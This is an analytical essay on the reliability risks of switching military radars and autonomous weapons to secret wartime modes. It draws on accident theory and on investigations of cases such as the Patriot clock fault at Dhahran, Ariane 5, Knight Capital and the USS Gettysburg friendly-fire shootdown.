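Suppose the stakes each year are equally likely to be 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32, w and persistence are both 0.9, and a failure loses as much as a success would gain, so h is 1. The table gives the best threshold for the first use, and the value of the mode under that policy, at two levels of stealth.

| Chance of failure at first use | Best threshold, stealth 0.45 | Value, stealth 0.45 | Best threshold, stealth 0.1 | Value, stealth 0.1 |
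|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16 | 24.6 | 16 | 18.6 |
| 10% | 16 | 21.1 | 16 | 15.1 |
| 25% | 8 | 16.2 | 16 | 9.9 |
| 40% | 1 | 12.1 | 16 | 4.7 |

When a mode has a fair chance of surviving exposure, a high risk of failure is a reason to use it sooner. With stealth at 0.45 and a 40% chance of failure, the owner should use the mode at the first opportunity, however minor. A failure in a minor event does little harm, and the repaired mode may still be a surprise in a major war. Waiting for stakes of 16 lowers the mode's value from 12.1 to 10.7. This loss is fairly small compared with the effect of the risk of failure itself, which halves the mode's value.

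When stealth is only 0.1, the best threshold stays at 16 as the chance of failure rises from zero to 40%, because a trial in a minor event would probably give the mode away and leave little to repair. But the value of the mode falls by three quarters over the same range. A force in this position may therefore be right to keep the mode secret but badly wrong about its value.

Secret testing is therefore especially valuable for the modes that are easiest to expose. If it reduced the chance of failure from 40% to 10%, the value of the low-stealth mode would rise from 4.7 to 15.1 without any change in when to use it. The Air Force's approved tests of operational settings at Nellis and Eglin could have this effect if conditions there are close enough to those of a war.

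Harm to one's own side can matter as much as the probability of failure. A 20% chance of a failure that does harm equal to three times the stakes gives the same k, 0.2, as a 40% chance of one that does harm equal to the stakes. This matters especially for autonomous weapons, because a shared fault could send many munitions at friendly radars before anyone intervened. If k is below zero, the owner should not use an untried mode in a major event. For example, with h at 1, a 60% chance of failure and stealth at 0.45, the best policy is to try the mode only when the stakes are 8 or less.

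These results depend on what a first use can reveal. A skirmish with one enemy radar may not expose a fault that appears only when hundreds of emitters are on the air, so success in a minor event would be weaker evidence than the illustration assumes. Being able to repair a fault within a year also does not help in a war that lasts a month, particularly if the fault is in withheld code. The illustration keeps the chance of failure constant while the owner waits, although engineers may change the equipment around an unused mode several times before it is used. Persistence does not capture this risk, because it measures only whether the mode would still surprise the enemy. If each year of waiting makes failure more likely, the case for holding out for a major war is weaker than the table suggests. How much weaker depends on the probability of failure, which is hard to estimate for a mode with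 almost no operating history.

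## What accident theory predicts when hidden settings are switched on

Since the 1980s, social scientists have disagreed about whether organisations can run complicated and dangerous technology for long without disaster. Their theories are based on cases such as nuclear plants, aircraft carriers and military alerts, so they apply to reserve modes only by analogy. They also don't give the probability of failure, which a planner needs to judge how much an untried mode is worth. But they do describe the conditions in which small faults spread, and switching to a crisis configuration creates several of them at once.

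### Normal accidents and nuclear alerts

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow rates technologies by how complex the interactions between their parts are and how tightly the parts are coupled. He argues that a technology high on both will eventually have an accident that nobody could have foreseen. He calls such accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's structure, even if they are rare.

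Accident theory grew out of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Scharre (2016) retells the accident as a warning about weapons in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*. A leaking seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut down two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve in their line closed, and a repair tag hid the warning light. A relief valve then opened and stuck, and its indicator failed too. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to discover the stuck one.

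Perrow also warned that extra safeguards can cause new kinds of accident by making a system more complex. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the example of a Michigan reactor where, in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Reserve modes are also safeguards of a sort, since US doctrine classes them as protection against jamming and interference.

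The political scientist Scott Sagan applied the theory to nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and concluded that it explained their safety record better than more optimistic theories did. One of his cases, reproduced on the nuclear policy blog Arms Control Wonk (2010), comes from the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. When US forces raised their alert level, crews at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California began fitting nuclear warheads to missiles. The base still went ahead with a missile test planned before the crisis, although a Soviet observer might have mistaken the launch for the start of an attack.

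The Pentagon devised the alert levels in 1959 to avoid confusion, so that forces could raise their readiness in a systematic, coordinated way, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Threats and Alerts*. But the test launch stayed on the schedule. *Driving Toward Nuclear War* (Glaeser, 2025) describes a similar oversight. On 27 October, an American U-2 spy plane on a routine flight to collect air samples from Soviet nuclear tests strayed into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters carrying nuclear missiles took off to protect it. A crisis configuration therefore also includes any peacetime routines that nobody remembered to change.

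### What a crisis order changes

After a crisis order, units would probably begin by loading wartime mission data. This step may not cause a failure, but the equipment would then rely on values that have never been tested in peacetime operation.

When hidden settings are switched on, dormant code starts to run. It takes memory and processor time from older code and passes its results to routines written for other inputs. A fault in the dormant code may therefore first appear as a failure in a component that has worked well for years.

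Militaries also lift peacetime restraints when they switch on hidden settings. Radars may transmit on all their frequencies, and jammers may operate outside their training areas. Launchers may receive permission to fire automatically, so a mistake that previously would only have produced a confusing display can now cause a weapon to fire.

Links between units multiply as more units connect. Ten connected radars and launchers form 45 pairs, and 30 form 435, so tripling the units creates nearly ten times as many pairs in which one unit's error could affect another. Many of those pairs may never have exchanged data before. Operators also have less time to intervene, because enemy missiles may already be on their way and many reserve modes are useful only if they act faster than the enemy can respond.

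The new data and code mainly add complexity, while the other changes mainly tighten coupling. *Machine Failing* (Ding 2024) summarises the dilemma that Perrow's theory implies when both increase. Tight coupling calls for central control, because small faults spread quickly, but complexity calls for decisions by local people who understand the equipment. The local crew may never have used a reserve mode, and the engineers who understand it may be at the other end of a jammed link.

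The order also changes how people behave. Glaeser, a sociologist, argues that troops who expect an attack rely less on distant superiors and more on the officers around them. On the same day as the stray U-2 flight, a Soviet missile battery shot down another U-2 over Cuba. The Soviet commander in Cuba had forbidden such an attack without his confirmation, but he was ill and his deputies could not reach him, so they acted without it. Many of Kennedy's advisers thought the attack was a deliberate escalation. An autonomous weapon would not disobey its orders in this way, but it would act on whatever permissions its crisis configuration contained, including ones its commanders had forgotten.

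### Five routes to failure

If an air-defence battery shot down a friendly aircraft on the first night of a war, investigators would have at least five explanations to consider, and a remedy for one might not address the others.

The reserve mode's code might contain a fault. Scharre cites industry figures of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has in some cases cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. At the lower rates, a reserve mode of 20,000 lines would still contain two to ten errors, though many might be harmless. A force could get a small block of code below these rates. According to Scharre, NASA reduced the errors in the space shuttle's roughly 500,000 lines to zero, but this took teams of engineers and much labour. A force would need enough engineers with security clearance to do the same for a secret mode.

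A wrong parameter value can do just as much damage when the code is perfect. If someone enters the wrong pulse interval for a friendly radar, the software will work as designed but compare each signal with the wrong value. Dulac and colleagues say that most software-related accidents come from mistakes about what the software should do, and that backup computers don't protect against these mistakes because they share them.

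Different versions of a file cause trouble even if each version is sound. Suppose friendly fighters switch to a reserve radar mode that only the latest threat library identifies as friendly. Batteries that have loaded that library will recognise the fighters, but others may not. US Air Force units have 72 hours to report an installation. If the batteries followed a similar rule, headquarters might not know which ones were out of date.

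A disagreement between linked systems may have contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988, which killed 290 people. Ding describes evidence that the ship's combat system automatically replaced the airliner's track number with one from another US ship. The old number then went to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. Anyone who looked up the old number would have received data on a descending aircraft, although the airliner was climbing.

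Removing a peacetime restraint can expose an existing fault. A false radar track is harmless while launchers are on standby but can lead to a shot once they are ready. ARI, a US policy group, describes such a case at a Patriot battery in 2003. A few trials without the restraint may not reveal the fault. The captain of the destroyer USS John S. McCain often used a backup steering mode that removed built-in safeguards. In August 2017 he switched to it about an hour before his crew lost track of which station controlled which propeller. The ship hit an oil tanker and ten sailors died.

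Both sides may also change their settings at the same time. Each can test its new modes against recordings of the enemy's old modes and guesses about the enemy's new ones, but not against the real new ones. Nobody will therefore have observed how the two sets of new modes interact before the war.

Scharre compares this problem to the stock market "flash crash" of May 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell nearly 10% within minutes. An automated program sold in 20 minutes what would normally have taken several hours, and rival firms' trading programs reacted to it and to one another. Investigators still dispute how much each factor contributed, even though they had the trading records. Exchanges now halt trading when prices fall too fast, but no one could impose such a halt on two armed forces at war.

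### A hypothetical first night

The following case is hypothetical, and its numbers are invented. Two neighbouring countries, East and West, go to war. Each has an automated network of radars, receivers, jammers and missile launchers, and each has reserve modes that are missing from the other's threat library.

| Time | What happens | Where a person could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Six hours earlier | Both countries order wartime settings. East also lets its launchers fire unless an operator objects within ten seconds. | A commander could require approval for each shot. |
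| 0 seconds | A western fighter turns on a reserve radar mode. East's receivers have no entry for it and match it to the nearest one, a cruise missile's seeker. | Nobody has time to check the match. Engineers could earlier have made the receivers report an unknown signal instead. |
| 1 second | East's network responds to the supposed missile by switching its radars to a reserve pulse pattern. | An operator could refuse the switch, if the design required consent. |
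| 3 seconds | A western jamming drone has no entry for that pattern, so it sends false echoes timed for an older radar. | Its remote crew could stop the jamming, if their link still worked. |
| 8 seconds | An eastern radar places the false echoes 23 kilometres away instead of 53, close to an eastern transport aircraft that has turned off its identification signal to avoid detection. East's network merges the echoes and the aircraft into one hostile track. | An operator could compare the track with flight plans. |
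| 10 seconds | The network warns the operator and starts the countdown. | The operator could veto the shot. |
| 20 seconds | A launcher fires at the transport aircraft. | The crew could destroy the missile in flight, if it had a self-destruct command. |

Short pulse intervals can cause this kind of range error. With 200 microseconds between pulses, an echo from 53 kilometres away first appears to come from 23 kilometres. The routine that normally corrects this fails on echoes that follow a different timing pattern.

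The operator's screen is also misleading. It shows a missile warning from the receivers and a false hostile track from the radar. The track exists only because East's radars reacted to the warning, but the two look like independent evidence. West may be misled in the same way. If its receivers had misclassified East's new pulse pattern as that of a radar guiding missiles, the launch would seem to confirm the error.

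Ten seconds may be enough for a veto. Citing research on attention, ARI argues that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal understanding of a situation and gain little after about seven. It proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, but would exempt time-critical defensive systems, which would probably include East's network. These figures rest partly on a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars, who know what a normal road looks like, whereas East's operator has never seen the radar's reserve mode in use.

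Something similar happened more slowly in 1962. The US Navy used practice depth charges to signal Soviet submarines near Cuba to surface, and sent Moscow an explanation of the signal. According to Glaeser, the explanation probably never reached the submarines. The crew of one, B-59, took the explosions for an attack, and its captain ordered a nuclear torpedo readied. The chief of staff of the submarine group, who happened to be on board, talked him out of it. East's network has no comparable check unless its designers add one.

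### Damage before anyone can intervene

Scharre's main argument is about the harm a system could do after its first mistake, before a person can correct it. He calls this the system's damage potential. It depends on the system's weapons, speed and range, and on how long a correction takes. All weapons of the same type count together, since they probably share the same flaw.

He compares two weapons that attack radars. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a known or likely target. The Harpy, a loitering munition, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If both had the same targeting error, the Harpy would have far more chances to find a wrong target, and its operators might be unable to recall it.

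Launching such weapons gradually can also limit the harm from a wrong setting. Suppose a wrong library entry makes Harpy-like munitions attack friendly radars, and operators discover the mistake after ten minutes. If they have been launching one munition a minute from a stock of 60, they can hold back most of the stock. If they launched all 60 at the start, they can only warn the radar crews to stop transmitting, which also prevents those crews from using radar to detect the enemy.

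This danger remains even when failure rates are low. Scharre points out that the sensors in a large campaign may observe friendly aircraft millions of times, which makes a one-in-10,000 chance of attacking one more dangerous than it may sound. If each observation carried that risk, two million observations would produce 200 attacks. The errors would cluster, because the same aircraft in the same mode would tend to cause the same mistake. Operators would then notice the pattern sooner, but several batteries might make the mistake before they did.

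The crisis configuration can also change how autonomous a weapon is. A designer must decide what an uncrewed vehicle does when it loses contact with its operators. Scharre calls the vehicle "fail-safe" if it attacks only targets that people have already approved, "fail-dangerous" if it may also defend itself with force, and "fail-deadly" if it may choose new targets. A force could store this choice as a single value in a file. If the wartime value were "fail-deadly", enemy jamming would make a supervised weapon fully autonomous, probably on the first night of the war.

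### When practice is forbidden

The main challenge to normal accident theory comes from studies of organisations that have avoided disaster. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) disputed the idea that organisations running hazardous, tightly coupled technology are bound to fail. It examined flight operations on US aircraft carriers, where the work is so complicated that nobody on or off the ship knows every task, and concluded that these operations owe as much to their history and continuity as to their design.

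If they are right, reserve modes will be hard to make reliable, because secrecy prevents the continuous practice from which carrier crews learned. A force can rehearse the switch, as the US Air Force does when it practises delivering and loading new data. But crews who are not allowed to transmit in a mode cannot spend years making small corrections to it.

Aircraft carriers may be a poor model for switching to wartime settings. Dulac and colleagues object that researchers observed the carriers in peacetime, when a captain could delay flights in bad weather, and that the carriers' technology was stable and well understood. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book on the theory, adds that the original studies covered only parts of organisations, such as flight operations, which may not represent the whole.

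Still, some of the practices that make aircraft carriers safe would suit reserve modes. Even the lowest-ranking sailor may abort a landing, though not order one. A force could likewise let any operator return a radar to its peacetime settings without asking permission, as long as this did not leave the radar defenceless against jamming.

High-reliability theorists also say that organisations can learn from simulations, stories and imagination when trial and error would be too dangerous. Dulac and colleagues consider this a less rigorous version of the hazard analysis that engineers already do. Either method would work in secret, but only for dangers that somebody thinks of.

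The US Navy's submarine safety record is more encouraging. The navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, then introduced SUBSAFE, a programme of strict checks on design, materials, construction and testing. According to Scharre, the navy has never lost a submarine certified under the programme. Such checks need inspectors with security clearance but do not require anyone to reveal a secret signal. But certified submarines sail in peacetime, so their record reflects practice as well as inspection. Scharre doubts that many armed forces could apply the same standards to all their autonomous weapons.

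### Faults that begin in procurement

Ding, a political scientist, thinks both schools start too late because they concentrate on what armed forces do with equipment once they have it. He traces many accidents to decisions that contractors and procurement officials made years earlier. In the usual "waterfall" method, developers set the requirements first and hear from users only near the end, when confusing displays and known hazards are expensive to correct.

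In the 1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer who had served on ships with earlier versions of the Vincennes's combat system, argued for a display showing how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. The developers did not include one. In 1988, the Vincennes's crew had to compare successive altitudes themselves, and they reported that the airliner was descending when it was climbing.

Ding's theory fits reserve modes well, because secrecy further weakens feedback from users. Developers may be allowed to consult only a few operators, none of whom has used the mode against a real enemy. Showing those operators an early version in a simulator might at least reveal a confusing display.

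Ding's one example of success is the American airlift from Kabul in 2021. Planning software struggled as the number of flights grew, and an Air Force team experienced in working with the software's users fixed it within 12 hours. The team could do this because people were already using the software and could describe the problem. With a reserve mode, users could do that only during the war. Mistakes in a flight schedule are also easier to survive than mistakes about targets, and Ding doubts that continuous updates suit systems such as nuclear command and control.

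The evidence for the theory is three accidents and one success, all American. Ding does not count the waterfall projects that never led to an accident, so his cases show how poor feedback can contribute to an accident but not how much it raises the risk.

### Reasons to doubt the prediction

Some reserve modes may make a force less tightly coupled. Suppose a secret radio mode lets neighbouring batteries communicate directly when the enemy jams the main network. A false track in the central computer would then no longer reach every launcher. Dulac and colleagues credit the safety of air traffic control to this kind of separation, in which controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct mistakes.

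Separation also blocks useful information. In the hypothetical case, cutting a battery off from East's network would have stopped it from merging another radar's false echoes with the transport aircraft, but it would also have stopped it from receiving the aircraft's flight plan. Fallback links are also less independent than they seem if they share an antenna, a power supply or a data file with the main network. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, an earthquake cut the main power supply, and the tsunami that followed disabled 12 of the 13 backup generators.

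A force could also keep a person in charge of each engagement. Scharre compares this to the automatic halts on stock exchanges, because it prevents one mistake from leading straight to the next. His example is an American system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells. It automatically marks no-fire areas around friendly aircraft, and an operator then confirms every target. A similar arrangement would have given East a second chance to save the transport aircraft, although the operator might have seen the same misleading screen and approved the shot.

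People can be good at distrusting new equipment. In September 1983 a new Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real attack would involve many more, and correctly reported a malfunction. Local judgement also prevented disaster on B-59, so the loss of central control that worries Glaeser can also help contain a crisis.

Normal accident theory is hard to test against such cases. A disaster supports it, a near miss can too, and a year without accidents does not refute it because the theory does not predict when an accident will happen. It would be easier to test if it predicted something more specific, for instance that faults become more frequent in the days after a configuration change and arise mainly between components that work properly on their own.

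The Cuban crisis seems to fit this prediction, since both U-2 incidents and the B-59 incident happened on a single day. But historians have searched that day for mistakes far more thoroughly than they have searched uneventful alerts. A fair test would compare faults before and after many changes of alert level, including uneventful ones. Armed forces may have the necessary records, but they have little reason to publish them.

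## Accident investigations: software in conditions it had not been tested for

In each of the accidents below, equipment faced running times, inputs or combinations of faults that earlier testing had not covered. The accidents are relevant to reserve modes only by analogy, since no public source confirms that a reserve mode played a part in any of them. Investigators could examine the code and recordings and question the crews afterwards, so these cases show in more detail than accident theory can how small faults become disasters.

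### The Patriot's clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A battery of Patriot air-defence missiles was protecting the air base there but did not fire. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, traced the failure to a fault in ordinary code that did harm only after the computer had run for many hours.

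When a Patriot radar detects a possible Scud, the computer predicts where the object will appear next and processes echoes only from that area, called the range gate. If the object turns up inside the gate, the computer confirms it as a Scud and tracks it. The prediction depends on the object's speed and the time of the last detection.

The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, so the program had to multiply the count by 0.1 to get seconds. A tenth has no exact binary form, just as a third has no exact decimal form. In binary it begins 0.000110011 and repeats the digits 0011 for ever, but the Patriot's registers had room for only 24 bits. GAO's figures fit a value cut off after 23 binary places, which leaves one bit for the sign. A tenth equals 838,860.8 divided by 2²³, and the computer kept only the whole number, 838,860. Each tick was therefore too short by

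0.8 / 2²³ = 0.0000000954 seconds

In 100 hours the clock ticks 3.6 million times, so by then it was slow by

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 = 0.343 seconds

A Scud travels several hundred metres in that time. GAO's text gives the Scud's speed as 3,750 miles per hour (1,676 metres per second), but its distances imply about 2,000 metres per second. The last column of the table uses the lower speed.

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in range gate, GAO (metres) | Shift at 1,676 m/s (metres) |
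|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 6 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 46 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 115 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 276 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 575 |

The choice of speed does not change the outcome. Patriot officials told GAO that the system cannot track a Scud once the gate has shifted by 50%. Israeli data showed a 20% shift after eight hours. The error grows steadily, so the shift reaches 50% after about 20 hours, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100.

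The numerical analyst Robert Skeel explained in *SIAM News* in 1992 that the Patriot's slow clock mattered because a software update was incomplete. When programmers adapted the system to fast ballistic missiles, they added a more accurate routine for converting the time, but they did not call it everywhere it was needed. The program needed only the time between two detections, so subtracting one slow reading from another would have nearly cancelled the error. Instead, it subtracted an inaccurate time from an accurate one, which left the whole accumulated error in the result. A reserve mode that adds new routines to old code could cause the same kind of mismatch.

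Nobody expected Patriot batteries to run for so long, because the Army had planned to use them in Europe, where they would operate for only a few hours in one place to avoid detection. Engineers designed the system to defend against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. In the Gulf, batteries stayed in permanent positions and for the first time faced Scuds, which flew at about five times the speed of sound.

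The Army had a warning on 11 February, when the Israeli data reached the Patriot project office. Officials assumed that other users did not run their systems for eight hours or more, but they corrected the software anyway and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they sent users a message that "very long run times" could shift the gate, without saying how long that was. Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock, but the crew had no reason to think it urgent. The corrected software arrived at Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Army officials blamed the delay on the difficulty of arranging transport in wartime.

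An endurance test would have caught the fault, but the Army ran one only after the war. It could also have found the fault in a few minutes by extrapolating from Israeli measurements, which came from data recorders attached to Israel's Patriots. American commanders had recorders too, but decided not to use them because they feared causing an unexpected shutdown. Commanders might be just as reluctant to attach recorders to a weapon on its first night in a reserve mode, when the recordings would be most valuable.

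### Old code in Ariane 5 and Knight Capital

Two civil accidents show more clearly what can go wrong with reused or dormant code. In both, investigators published the details of the software, which armed forces seldom do.

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. That July, the inquiry board, chaired by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the failure to navigation software carried over from Ariane 4. The faulty code aligned the navigation unit while the rocket stood on the pad, and served no purpose after lift-off. Ariane 4's designers had let it keep running into the flight so that the launch team could restart a countdown halted late without a long realignment. Ariane 5 kept the code even though it didn't need this feature.

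One step in the navigation software converted a 64-bit number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit whole number, which cannot exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4, the number never reached that limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity about five times as fast, and the number exceeded the limit some 37 seconds into the launch sequence. The backup navigation computer shut down, and the main one followed within a tenth of a second because it ran identical code, which made this a common-mode failure. The flight computer then read a diagnostic message from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits.

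The programmers had identified seven variables that might overflow and protected four of them. To save processing time, they left the other three unprotected, reasoning that physical limits or a large safety margin would keep the values small. They were right about Ariane 4. Its successful flights were good evidence that the code worked, but only for the range of numbers that Ariane 4 produced. The imaginary radar with a much shorter pulse interval has the same problem.

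The board found that engineers could have exposed the fault on the ground by feeding a real navigation unit signals that simulated Ariane 5's planned trajectory. The unit's specification did not include that trajectory, and the tests of the whole system used a computer simulation in place of the unit. After the accident, engineers ran the actual software with data from the flight and reproduced the failure.

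Knight Capital, a US trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012 after accidentally reactivating a function it had stopped using in 2003, according to a 2013 US Securities and Exchange Commission order against the firm. The function, Power Peg, was still on the eight servers that sent out customers' orders. New software reused a flag, a marker attached to an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new software to only seven of the servers, so the eighth ran Power Peg when it received flagged orders.

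By then Power Peg no longer worked properly. It had relied on another part of the program to count the shares traded and stop it when an order was complete. Knight moved that counter in 2005 and did not retest Power Peg, which nobody used any more. The revived code therefore kept trading on orders it had already filled, and turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades. Knight's staff then made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers that had it, which caused marked orders to switch on Power Peg there too.

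The accident combined a fault in dormant code with a mismatch between software versions, two of the ways a crisis configuration can fail. Like Knight's flag, an order to adopt wartime settings may start different software on units that missed the last update. Dormant code can also stop working if engineers change something it depends on, even if no one edits the code itself.

Knight could have caught the fault by sending one marked order through each server in a test environment or by comparing the software versions on all eight servers. It could also have deleted Power Peg. A force can't delete a reserve mode that it means to use, so it would have to retest the mode whenever it changed the surrounding code.

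### Aircraft that matched the profile of a missile

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down two coalition aircraft and killed three airmen. In the better documented case, the main fault was a badly chosen set of values. Automatic operation and missing communications links removed chances to notice the mistake.

On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes on radars. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the criteria were very broad because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. A threat library that uses wide ranges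 to cover foreign reserve modes runs the same risk of matching something friendly.

The battery tried to identify the aircraft using identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which sends a coded radio challenge that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. The Tornado did not reply. The board concluded that its transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that did not trigger a cockpit warning. The battery could send the encrypted challenge but had not loaded the codes for a simpler unencrypted one that all coalition aircraft used. Those codes might not have saved the Tornado if its whole transponder had lost power, but the board considered their absence a contributory factor.

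The battery was also without its communications suite, which was still on its way from the United States, so it contacted its battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The crew therefore lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. The board thought this poor connection might also explain why the battery had trouble getting the missing codes.

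The board found that the crew had about one minute to decide, and that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited for its flight path to change. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a US Army study of the human side of the system, gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may have different starting points. The board's figure is probably the better guide to what the crew could have done, because the board examined this incident directly, with witness statements from both countries.

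In the other shootdown, a Patriot classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile system. A friendly radar that switched to an unfamiliar reserve mode could cause the same mistake.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriots operated largely automatically and that the Army trained operators to trust the software. This approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but the conditions were very different. In 30 days the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile.

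Earlier tests had revealed much of this. Hawley found that operational tests had shown that the Patriot misclassified tracks, but that neither software upgrades nor operator training had fully dealt with the problem. The Defense Science Board noted that encrypted IFF had also performed poorly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, told Government Executive (*Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, 2003) that joint tests as far back as the early 1990s had found communication problems in identifying aircraft.

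The tests had not shown whether operators could make up for the computer's mistakes. According to Hawley, the Army assumed they could and never checked. A suitable test would have presented a normally trained crew with many friendly aircraft and a few missiles, with some transponders broken and some links cut, and counted the wrong shots. The Army tested revised software and a new command post in 2006, and Hawley reports that shots at friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". He thought the crews in that test had been poorly trained as well, which makes it hard to say how much the software contributed.

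### A Danish frigate loses its missiles

Testers knew about the Patriot's weakness years before. The Danish frigate *Iver Huitfeldt* had one weakness that its crew knew about and apparently another that nobody had discovered. On 9 March 2024 the frigate shot down four drones over the southern Red Sea in just under an hour, but it could not fire its air-defence missiles for about 30 minutes of that time.

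The crew blamed a fault between the ship's radar and its combat system, and also reported that many shells had exploded too early. In its official account, *Redegørelse (uklassificeret udgave)* (2024), the Danish Defence Command (Forsvarskommandoen) provisionally concluded instead that a fault arose in one of the ship's two missile launcher systems after the first missile left it, then spread to the other system after the ship had fired two more missiles. Investigators found no earlier record of this fault and no sign that the radar was faulty. The crew later accidentally triggered an error in the command system, but the missiles were already unavailable by then.

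The crew's mistake was understandable. The Danish procurement agency already knew of a software weakness in a radar and fire-control interface that let certain operator actions lock the system. During training in Britain in 2023, the crew had trouble at least twice passing data between the ship's command system and one of its radars. The accepted explanation at the time was that the simulation had caused the trouble and that nothing similar could happen in combat. The crew changed how they operated the equipment to avoid the problem.

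That explanation matters for reserve modes even though the radar was probably not to blame in March. Simulators are among the few places where many crews can use wartime settings, so a force that habitually attributes odd behaviour to the simulator would disregard much of the evidence it can gather in secret.

The wrong diagnosis also affected how the ship was used. On 13 March, the procurement agency told the crew to stop guiding missiles with the suspect radar and use it only to watch for aircraft. The next day, commanders decided to move the ship to a less dangerous part of the Red Sea. The agency lifted the restriction on 21 March, after concluding that the radar was not the cause. Similarly, if a reserve mode seemed to fail on the first night of a war, a force might stop using it even though the fault was elsewhere.

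The shell failures are harder to explain. The Maritime Executive's *Danish Frigate's Weapons Malfunctioned During Houthi Drone Attack* quotes the captain's complaint that about half the shells burst just after leaving the gun. He wrote that they were more than 30 years old, with a newer fuze that seemed unsuitable for combat. Forsvarskommandoen could not reproduce such a high failure rate from the data or by firing shells from the same batches on another frigate. The crew may have overestimated the failures, or the fuzes may have been set off by something in the engagement that was missing from the test firing.

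The ship survived because it had different kinds of weapons. Its main gun kept firing while the missiles were unavailable, although one of its smaller guns also jammed and could not be used until after the fight. Forsvarskommandoen judged that losing the missiles added only a limited risk against drones, but that the risk would have been greater if enemy missiles had arrived at the same time.

The defence minister told a parliamentary committee, in an answer published by Folketinget, the Danish parliament, that Denmark could not send a frigate on a combat mission while the search for the fault continued. In *Status på afdækning af fejl på luftforsvarsmissilsystemet på Iver Huitfeldt*, Poulsen (2024) said in December 2024 that he expected the work to finish early the next year. The cause was still uncertain nine months after the engagement, so it was hard to say which test would have caught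 the fault. Firing several missiles in quick succession from both launcher systems is a reasonable guess, but that test would be expensive to repeat often.

### USS *Gettysburg* and the missing identification

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the US Navy cruiser *Gettysburg* fired at two American F/A-18 fighters over the Red Sea after mistaking them for Houthi anti-ship missiles. It destroyed one, whose crew ejected, and narrowly missed the other. Linked systems had conflicting information, and the problem was made worse because operators didn't know that the links were failing.

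The ship recognised friendly aircraft mainly through IFF and Link 16, a data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. Both had had problems for weeks. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the Navy's investigation, which described out-of-date IFF displays and IFF replies that did not correlate with the network that combines radar data from several ships and aircraft. If the software can't attach a reply to the right track, a friendly aircraft may answer correctly and still appear unidentified.

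Link 16 failed for about three hours on the evening before the shootdown, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The two missiles followed at 11:25 and 11:26 pm Greenwich time on 21 December, after midnight in the Red Sea. By then some on the ship believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and the two fighters were labelled "unknown". The investigation attributed the mistake partly to a "false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

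Other sources of information were weak too. The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the engagements. An early-warning aircraft overhead had radar trouble. Once the shooting started, someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the carrier group's watch did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes.

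U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) mainly blames human failures: too little joint training, a crew that did not challenge bad decisions forcefully enough, and poor cohesion across the group. The cruiser had operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the incident. The investigation also concluded that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to him.

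A Navy officer told TWZ and other reporters that the IFF software problem was "not just a cruiser issue" and affected ships across the fleet. Since the incident, the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, the combat system that the *Gettysburg* and many other warships use. The summary from U.S. Fleet Forces Command does not mention the software, so someone who read only the summary would miss a common-mode fault.

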